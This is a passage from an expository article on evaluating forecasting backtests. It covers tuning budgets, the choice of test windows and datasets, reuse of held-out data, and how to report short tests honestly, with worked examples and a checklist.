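Simple benchmarks usually get less tuning, because researchers have more reason to improve the method they are proposing. *Hyperparameter Tuning MLPs for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2024) tuned a simple linear model with up to 50 trials per dataset. The tuned model beat TBATS, the strongest model overall in a public collection of forecasting results, on 7 of 20 datasets. The study concludes that carefully tuned linear models should be included among the benchmarks, although it does not separate the effect of tuning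 from the merits of the linear model.

The obvious remedy is to give every model the same tuning budget, but an equal budget is hard to define when some models' trials fail more often than others'. *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave each of six neural networks 20 trials per dataset and kept the settings with the lowest validation error. On the largest dataset, electricity use, 85% of TimeMixer's trials ran out of memory, compared with 10% of Autoformer's, which left TimeMixer with about three usable trials and Autoformer with about 18. TimeMixer came fifth of six on that dataset but first on the smallest, where only 10% of its trials failed. The shortage of usable trials may explain part of the difference.

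*Machine Learning for Predicting Chaotic Systems* (2024) notes that computing time can also differ greatly between methods that follow the same search rules. Another approach is to tune the corresponding setting in each model. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) did this for 24 forecasting models, mainly tuning how much past data each one used. It warns that the resulting ranking holds only for the settings and ranges it searched, so other models might do as well with different settings or ranges.

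A firm can avoid much of this difficulty by giving each model the time and computing power it would use for that model in practice. A researcher comparing methods in general has no such budget to go by, and should at least state how many settings they tried for each model and how many trials failed.

### Choosing the test window afterwards

The firm's test week ran from Monday to Sunday. If the window had ended on Friday, A's RMSE would have been 2.24 and B's would still have been 4.00. A forecaster who saw both results could justify either window, for example by arguing that five working days are typical or that a full week is fairer.

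Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often choosing where the held-out period starts produces a false positive. They compared a simple model with one that had an extra, useless coefficient, and started the held-out period at every point between 10% and 90% of the way through the data. The lowest p-value was below 5% about 15% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. The problem grows with the number of extra coefficients.

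False alarms were most likely with short test windows. When Hansen and Timmermann considered only start dates between 80% and 90% of the way through the data, the false-alarm rate was still above 10%. Real improvements were easiest to detect with an early start and a long test. A significant result that appears only in a short final window is therefore more suspect than one from a long window. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% after searching all the start dates, the lowest p-value has to be below 1.3% instead of 5%. These figures are for their test of nested models, so they are only a guide for other comparisons.

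They then re-examined forecasts of monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. One model used the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds. It appeared to beat a constant forecast when the test began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not when it began earlier or later. Its lowest p-value across start dates was 0.034, which rose above 0.10 after correcting for the search over those dates. A model based on dividend yields had a lowest p-value below 0.001, and its advantage remained significant after the same correction.

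Forecasters can also choose the length of the training window. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, note that studies of monthly exchange rates had used training windows of between 93 and 216 months. Trying many lengths and reporting the best produces false successes, but using a single arbitrary length can miss a real success, for example if a predictive relationship lasted only a few years.

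They solve this by running the test for many lengths, taking either the largest or the average result, and comparing it with a stricter critical value that allows for the search. When they applied this to exchange-rate models, they found stronger evidence of forecasting ability than earlier studies had. So a search does not have to produce misleading results, as long as the test accounts for all of it.

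### Choosing the datasets afterwards

Researchers proposing a new forecasting method usually test it on three to six public datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) asked how many methods could look best if their supporters chose the datasets. They ran 13 methods on a varied collection of benchmark datasets, then used a percentage error measure to rank the methods on every possible subset of a given size.

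With a favorable selection of four datasets, 46% of the methods could rank first and 77% could rank in the top three. With three datasets, these figures rose to 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still rank in the top three. Informer, a neural network that ranked anywhere from first to last on single datasets, could look like the best method on a selection of five.

These are worst cases, since they assume that someone searches every selection of datasets for the most flattering one. They show how weak the evidence from four datasets is when a reader doesn't know how the researchers chose them, but they don't show how often researchers cheat. Even datasets chosen honestly can mislead by chance. Roque and colleagues found that going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

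*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives a more absurd example from time-series classification, where the task is to label whole series. The supposed improvement to a standard method was to delete the first quarter of every series. The new version beat the original on all 20 datasets selected for display but did worse on most of the archive.

A firm with thousands of products may be tempted to report results only for those its model forecast well. It can avoid this by scoring all the products, or by drawing a random sample before it runs any model.

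### When reuse does little harm

White considers some reuse of data practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study. A rule against looking at the held-out window twice would also stop a firm from fixing an obvious bug that the first look revealed. It is therefore useful to know when reuse does little damage.

Suppose a forecaster compares $m$ equally good models over a long window of $n$ days, and that each pair has normal errors with a correlation of $r$. Selection then lowers the winning RMSE, on average, by a proportion of no more than about

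$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-r^2)\ln m}{n}} .$$

The bias depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so it grows slowly as more are tried. A longer window reduces it much faster. With a year of daily errors and a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best of ten models lowers the RMSE by at most about 3.5%, and choosing the best of a thousand lowers it by at most about 6%.

A bias of that size hardly matters if the winner beats the benchmark by 30%, but it could account for all of a 3% improvement. This is a concern when researchers repeatedly use the same few datasets. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto give a sample results table in which three recent methods have mean squared errors of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on one dataset. They argue that progress on such tables may reflect specialisation to the datasets. Even if each researcher used the held-out data only once, others build on the methods that happened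 to score well on it.

Reusing the held-out days also does less harm when the forecaster only needs to choose a model, not estimate its error. In Cerqueira and colleagues' study, for example, choosing on a single holdout usually led to a model almost as accurate as the best of the 50 candidates. But those holdouts were much longer than seven days, so the result does not justify choosing among 50 models on one week.

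Forecasting competitions have mostly prevented reuse of the held-out data instead of measuring how much harm it does. According to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, entrants in the M-competitions and Kaggle contests forecast unpublished data, and the M6 competition scored entrants on future asset prices. Even when entrants can't tune on the outcomes, the winner's score is likely to be too low because it is the lowest of many.

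A firm with daily data that has used its held-out week to choose a model can wait seven days for a new test week. It can then score the chosen model on that week, provided that it changes nothing in between. It should also score the rejected models and the benchmark on the new week. If the winner's RMSE rises from 3 to 5 while the others stay the same, its lead was probably luck. If all the RMSEs rise together, the new week was harder to forecast.

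## How to report a short backtest

A manager who took no part in the firm's test can judge it only from the written report. Suppose the analyst writes:

> Model B reduces RMSE by 14%. In a test on held-out data, its RMSE was 4.00 units, compared with 4.63 for model A.

Both figures are correct, but the report is misleading. "Reduces" suggests that B will also be more accurate in other weeks. The manager can't tell that the test lasted seven days, that A had the lower MAE, or that the ranking depended on one Saturday.

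### What to state

The checklist starts with the conditions of the test, because the reader needs them to understand the scores.

| What to state | Reason |
|---|---|
| The dates of the held-out window, the forecast origins and the horizon | Errors usually grow with the horizon |
| How often the forecaster updated and refitted each model | The scores apply only to a model that runs on the same schedule |
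| The data vintage | Later corrections can make a model look too accurate |
| Every input, and when its values became available | Some inputs, such as observed weather, are unknown at the forecast origin |
| How the forecaster tuned each model, on which dates and with how many trials | A model can win because it received more tuning |
| How many models and settings the forecaster tried, including abandoned ones | The lowest of many RMSEs is partly luck |
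| Whether anyone had seen the held-out days before fixing the models | Those days may have influenced the choice of model |
| The benchmark's scores on the same dates | An RMSE alone doesn't show whether the week was easy to forecast |
| The error for each day and horizon | One bad day can decide the ranking |
| A second error measure | RMSE and MAE can favour different models |
| A confidence interval or test for the difference | Two equally accurate models rarely get the same score |
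| The forecasts and the code | Other people can check the scores and calculate new ones |

Most of the conditions fit in a small table. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) has one with nine rows, covering the data source, dates, split, horizon of 20 business days and ten rolling-origin windows. One row shows that the study used the median as the forecast when a model produced a range of possible values. The median suits MAE, the study's error measure, better than RMSE. Another row shows that the study used different benchmarks for its two relative scores, so readers should not compare those scores with each other.

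Reports often leave out how much searching preceded the result. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) examined 91 papers on trading with language models. Of these, 63% included a buy-and-hold benchmark, but only five papers deducted trading costs, guarded against leakage and also reported how many strategies they had tried. The review proposes a six-line reporting minimum, which includes the date when the language model's training data end. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a smaller review, also found the search history poorly documented. Of the ten papers it could assess for test length, eight had no continuous test lasting at least a year.

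A forecaster can provide evidence that the test days were unseen. For *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026), the researchers wrote their plan in advance and logged its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The log shows that they fixed the final test procedure about five hours before opening the data. A separate AI agent then recalculated the main error tables from the saved forecasts with its own code and got the same results. The study notes that this check was neither human peer review nor a full reproduction. A firm can do something simpler, such as emailing each evening's forecasts to a colleague before the next day's sales begin.

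A second error measure can matter even in a long test. In a two-year test on French electricity prices, Lago and colleagues compared an average of four neural networks with an average of four linear models. The linear models had a 9% lower RMSE but a 2% higher MAE, so readers given only one measure would not have seen the disagreement.

Releasing the forecasts lets readers calculate whichever measure reflects the errors that matter most to them, and lets later researchers run significance tests against the forecasts. The public archive of *TS-Arena* contains the data given to the models, the outcomes and every reference model's forecasts for each round. Its maintainers add data every quarter and ask users to cite the version they used.

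### How published guidelines compare

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIFORGE, a 19-item checklist. A panel of 46 disease modellers and forecast users scored draft items from 1 to 10 over three rounds. Items averaging at least 8 stayed, and those between 5 and 7 were discussed at a final meeting. The checklist therefore represents expert agreement, not evidence that each item improves research.

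The table compares EPIFORGE with the advice for electricity prices and for machine learning.

| | Lago and colleagues | Hewamalage and colleagues | Pollett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test length | At least a year | Many origins if there are enough data | State the time span and justify it |
| Refitting | Daily | Depends on the method | Describe how the model is fitted |
| Benchmark | Leading open-source models | The simplest suitable forecasts, such as seasonal naive | A simple or established model, where possible |
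| Error measure | Relative MAE, alone or with others | Depends on the series | Define it and justify it |
| Significance test | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Number of models tried | Not covered | Not covered | State it for each stage of validation |
| Protecting the test data | Tune on separate data | Avoid leakage | State whether the researchers were blinded to them |
| Data and code | Open data, and preferably open code | Not covered | Share them or explain why not |

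All three recommend a benchmark and a suitable error measure. They differ mainly because Pollett and colleagues set standards only for reporting, while the other two also advise on how to run the test. The firm's test fails the electricity checklist because it covers only seven days and one series. The firm could satisfy every relevant EPIFORGE item by describing the test honestly, but the test would still be too short to show which model is better.

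Lago and colleagues also recommend reporting computing time. Their neural network took two to five minutes to refit each day, compared with at most ten seconds for a linear model that was nearly as accurate. Lago and colleagues would not rely on RMSE alone for electricity prices, because trading costs rise in proportion to the error rather than its square. Hewamalage and colleagues don't recommend any single measure for all series.

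None of the three checklists explicitly lists the data vintage. This omission is surprising for epidemic forecasting, because later data revisions can change which model looks best. The closest EPIFORGE item is whether the researchers made their forecasts in real time or retrospectively. EPIFORGE also covers the uncertainty of the forecasts, such as a range for next week's cases, which differs from the uncertainty of an RMSE calculated from only a few forecasts.

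### An example of good disclosure

Gondal, Qudous and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality*, forecast hourly levels of fine particles in Beijing a week at a time. They compared three models: SARIMAX, a regression model with seasonal terms; Prophet, which adds up a trend, seasonal patterns and the effects of other variables; and NeuralProphet, a version of Prophet with learned effects of past values. They tested the models on 23 week-long forecasts between January and June 2025. They scored every model on the same 3,624 hours, which were those with complete data out of the 3,864 in the test weeks.

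One paper states that its test period "had already been examined during model development", so it could not serve as an untouched test. The paper also lists what was fixed before anyone looked at the reported results, including the candidate settings and the hours to score. Readers can then see which choices those results could not have influenced, although earlier work on the same period might have influenced them.

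Gondal and colleagues compared refitting each model every week with leaving it unchanged and correcting its forecasts by a weighted average of its past weekly errors. To estimate the uncertainty of each comparison, they calculated the difference between the two methods' MAEs in each week. They then resampled these differences 2,000 times in blocks of three consecutive weeks, much as White's Reality Check resamples runs of days, and took the middle 95% of the resampled averages as the interval for the average difference.

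| First method | Second method | Difference in MAE (μg/m³) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SARIMAX | Uncorrected SARIMAX | −0.49 | −3.91 to 2.25 |
| Corrected Prophet | Uncorrected Prophet | −6.13 | −14.01 to −0.99 |
| Corrected NeuralProphet | Uncorrected NeuralProphet | −9.25 | −18.98 to −0.25 |
| Corrected Prophet | Refitted Prophet | −0.94 | −1.90 to 0.73 |

A negative difference favours the first method. The correction clearly helped Prophet, but the small gain for SARIMAX could be due to chance. The study also reports that the interval for NeuralProphet included zero when the blocks were four weeks long instead of three. It warns that an interval containing zero does not show that two methods are equally accurate, and that 23 weeks are too few for general conclusions.

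The most important thing to disclose is what inputs the models received. Here, they received the actual future levels of four gases, which would be unknown in a real forecast. With these inputs, the unchanged SARIMAX model had an MAE of 30.5, 75% below that of the best simple benchmark, which repeated the last day's values. Without them, its MAE was 115.2, only 5% below the benchmark's, and Prophet's was 10% above the benchmark's. The versions without gases might have done better if the researchers had retuned them. Even so, most of the apparent skill came from knowing the gas levels, and readers can see this only because the study reports both versions and the benchmark.

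Gondal and colleagues trained NeuralProphet with three random seeds, the numbers that determine its random starting point. Without refitting or correction, the three runs had MAEs of 53.4, 52.4 and 34.9. Prophet's MAE was 43.9, so a report using only one seed could have ranked either model first. Any report on a model whose training involves randomness should give the results for several seeds.

The disclosure could still be better. The abstract omits that the test period had already been examined, and the researchers don't report how many earlier versions they tried on it.

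### A sound report of the firm's week

The firm's analyst could write:

> Models A and B forecast daily demand one day ahead for one week, Monday to Sunday. The firm fitted both models before the week began and did not refit them. B had the lower RMSE (4.00 units against 4.63), but A had the lower MAE (3.71 against 4.00). Repeating the previous week's demand gave an RMSE of 5.86 and an MAE of 5.14. The RMSE ranking depends on Saturday, when A missed by 10 units and B by 4. Over the other six days, A's RMSE was 2.89 and B's was 4.00. The difference in squared errors could easily be chance (Diebold–Mariano test, p = 0.70). One week is too short to show which model is more accurate over a year, or whether A usually forecasts Saturdays badly.

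The analyst should include the table of daily forecasts, the calendar dates, the data vintage, the inputs and the tuning history. If there is room for only one sentence, the analyst could write, "Over one week, B had a 14% lower RMSE than A but a higher MAE, and neither difference was significant."

### Wording for common results

Inconclusive results are common even in tests much longer than a week. Gogas tested 59 monthly series, typically over about five years. The chosen model's twelve-month forecasts were significantly better than the benchmark's in 8% of cases, significantly worse in 17%, and not significantly different in the other 75%. Forecasters therefore need a clear way to report an inconclusive result.

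| Result | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| One model has a lower RMSE, but the difference is not significant | "B's RMSE was 14% lower over seven days. The difference could be chance (p = 0.70)." |
| RMSE and MAE disagree | "A was closer on most days, but B avoided A's one large error. The better choice depends on how much large errors cost." |
| No model is significantly better than the benchmark | "This test did not show that any model forecasts better than repeating last week's demand." |
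| The benchmark has the lowest error | "Repeating last week's demand was more accurate than every model in this test." |
| The forecaster chose the winner on the held-out days | "C had the lowest RMSE of the ten models. Its error in use will probably be higher, because the firm chose it on these days." |
| The forecaster had already examined the held-out days | "These days may have influenced the model's design, so the test does not independently confirm its accuracy." |
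| A long test finds a significant difference | "B's RMSE was 8% lower than A's over 52 weeks (95% interval: 3% to 13%). The test included only one Christmas." |

The last row uses invented figures for a longer test. After a non-significant result, the forecaster should not write that the models are equally accurate.

Fixing the wording in advance prevents the forecaster from softening it after seeing the result. Gogas's program labels a model "useful" only if its RMSE is at least 10% below the benchmark's, the difference is significant at 5%, and there is no strong sign of overfitting. It labels a model "weak" if the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, or if the improvement is significant but smaller than 10%. If the p-value is above 0.10, it reports "no usable model" because "the lead could be chance".

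These labels can mislead without the numbers. Against the seasonal naive benchmark, model A had a 21% lower RMSE and a p-value of 0.02, so it would meet both numerical conditions for "useful". Model B had a 32% lower RMSE but a p-value of 0.28, so the verdict would be "no usable model". A manager who saw only the labels would think the test had shown A to be better than B, which it had not. "Not shown to beat the benchmark" would be a more accurate label for B.

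### Signs of a weak backtest

None of these signs proves that a result is wrong, but each is a reason to ask for more information:

- The report gives a percentage improvement but not the number of forecasts behind it.
- It doesn't give the dates of the training and test data, so nobody can check whether they overlap. Lago and colleagues cite ten papers on electricity prices with this fault.
- The test window starts or ends on an unusual date, or leaves out some days, without explanation.
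- The researchers tuned their own model but copied the settings of its competitors. One study of French electricity prices took them from work on a different market with different inputs.
- The main evidence of forecasting skill is a high R².
- The winning margin is small and the report gives only one run of a model with random training.
- There is no simple benchmark, or the benchmark ignores an obvious pattern such as the time of day.

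A missing benchmark is often the easiest fault to check, because repeating the last value takes almost no computation. Hewamalage and colleagues compared this simple forecast with Autoformer, a neural network whose developers had tested it on exchange rates. At the longest horizon, 720 days, the developers reported a mean squared error of 1.447, while repeating the last value gave 0.817. The simple forecast was also better at the three shorter horizons.

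An unsuitable benchmark can be just as misleading. The paper that introduced Informer, another neural network, won an award at a leading AI conference in 2021. Informer's mean squared error was 0.269 on hourly electrical transformer temperatures, compared with 0.659 for a standard statistical model that ignored the daily and yearly patterns. When Hewamalage and colleagues added those patterns to the statistical model, its error fell to 0.140.

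Charts of forecasts against actual values are also weak evidence of accuracy. A forecast that repeats yesterday's value traces the actual curve one day late, so the two lines look close. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between them, but the error is the vertical gap on each date. A good forecast can also look implausible. Hewamalage and colleagues compared several forecasts of the next 60 values of a simulated random walk, all made from one origin. A flat line at the last known value had an RMSE of 3.04, while a neural network's forecast had an RMSE of 35.22.

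Rerunning the code can reveal a lucky result. The paper on FiLM, a third neural network, reported a mean squared error of 0.727 for the 720-day exchange-rate forecasts, which would have beaten the simple forecast's 0.817. Hewamalage and colleagues ran the published code in five trials, each averaging five random seeds, and got errors between 1.10 and 1.49.
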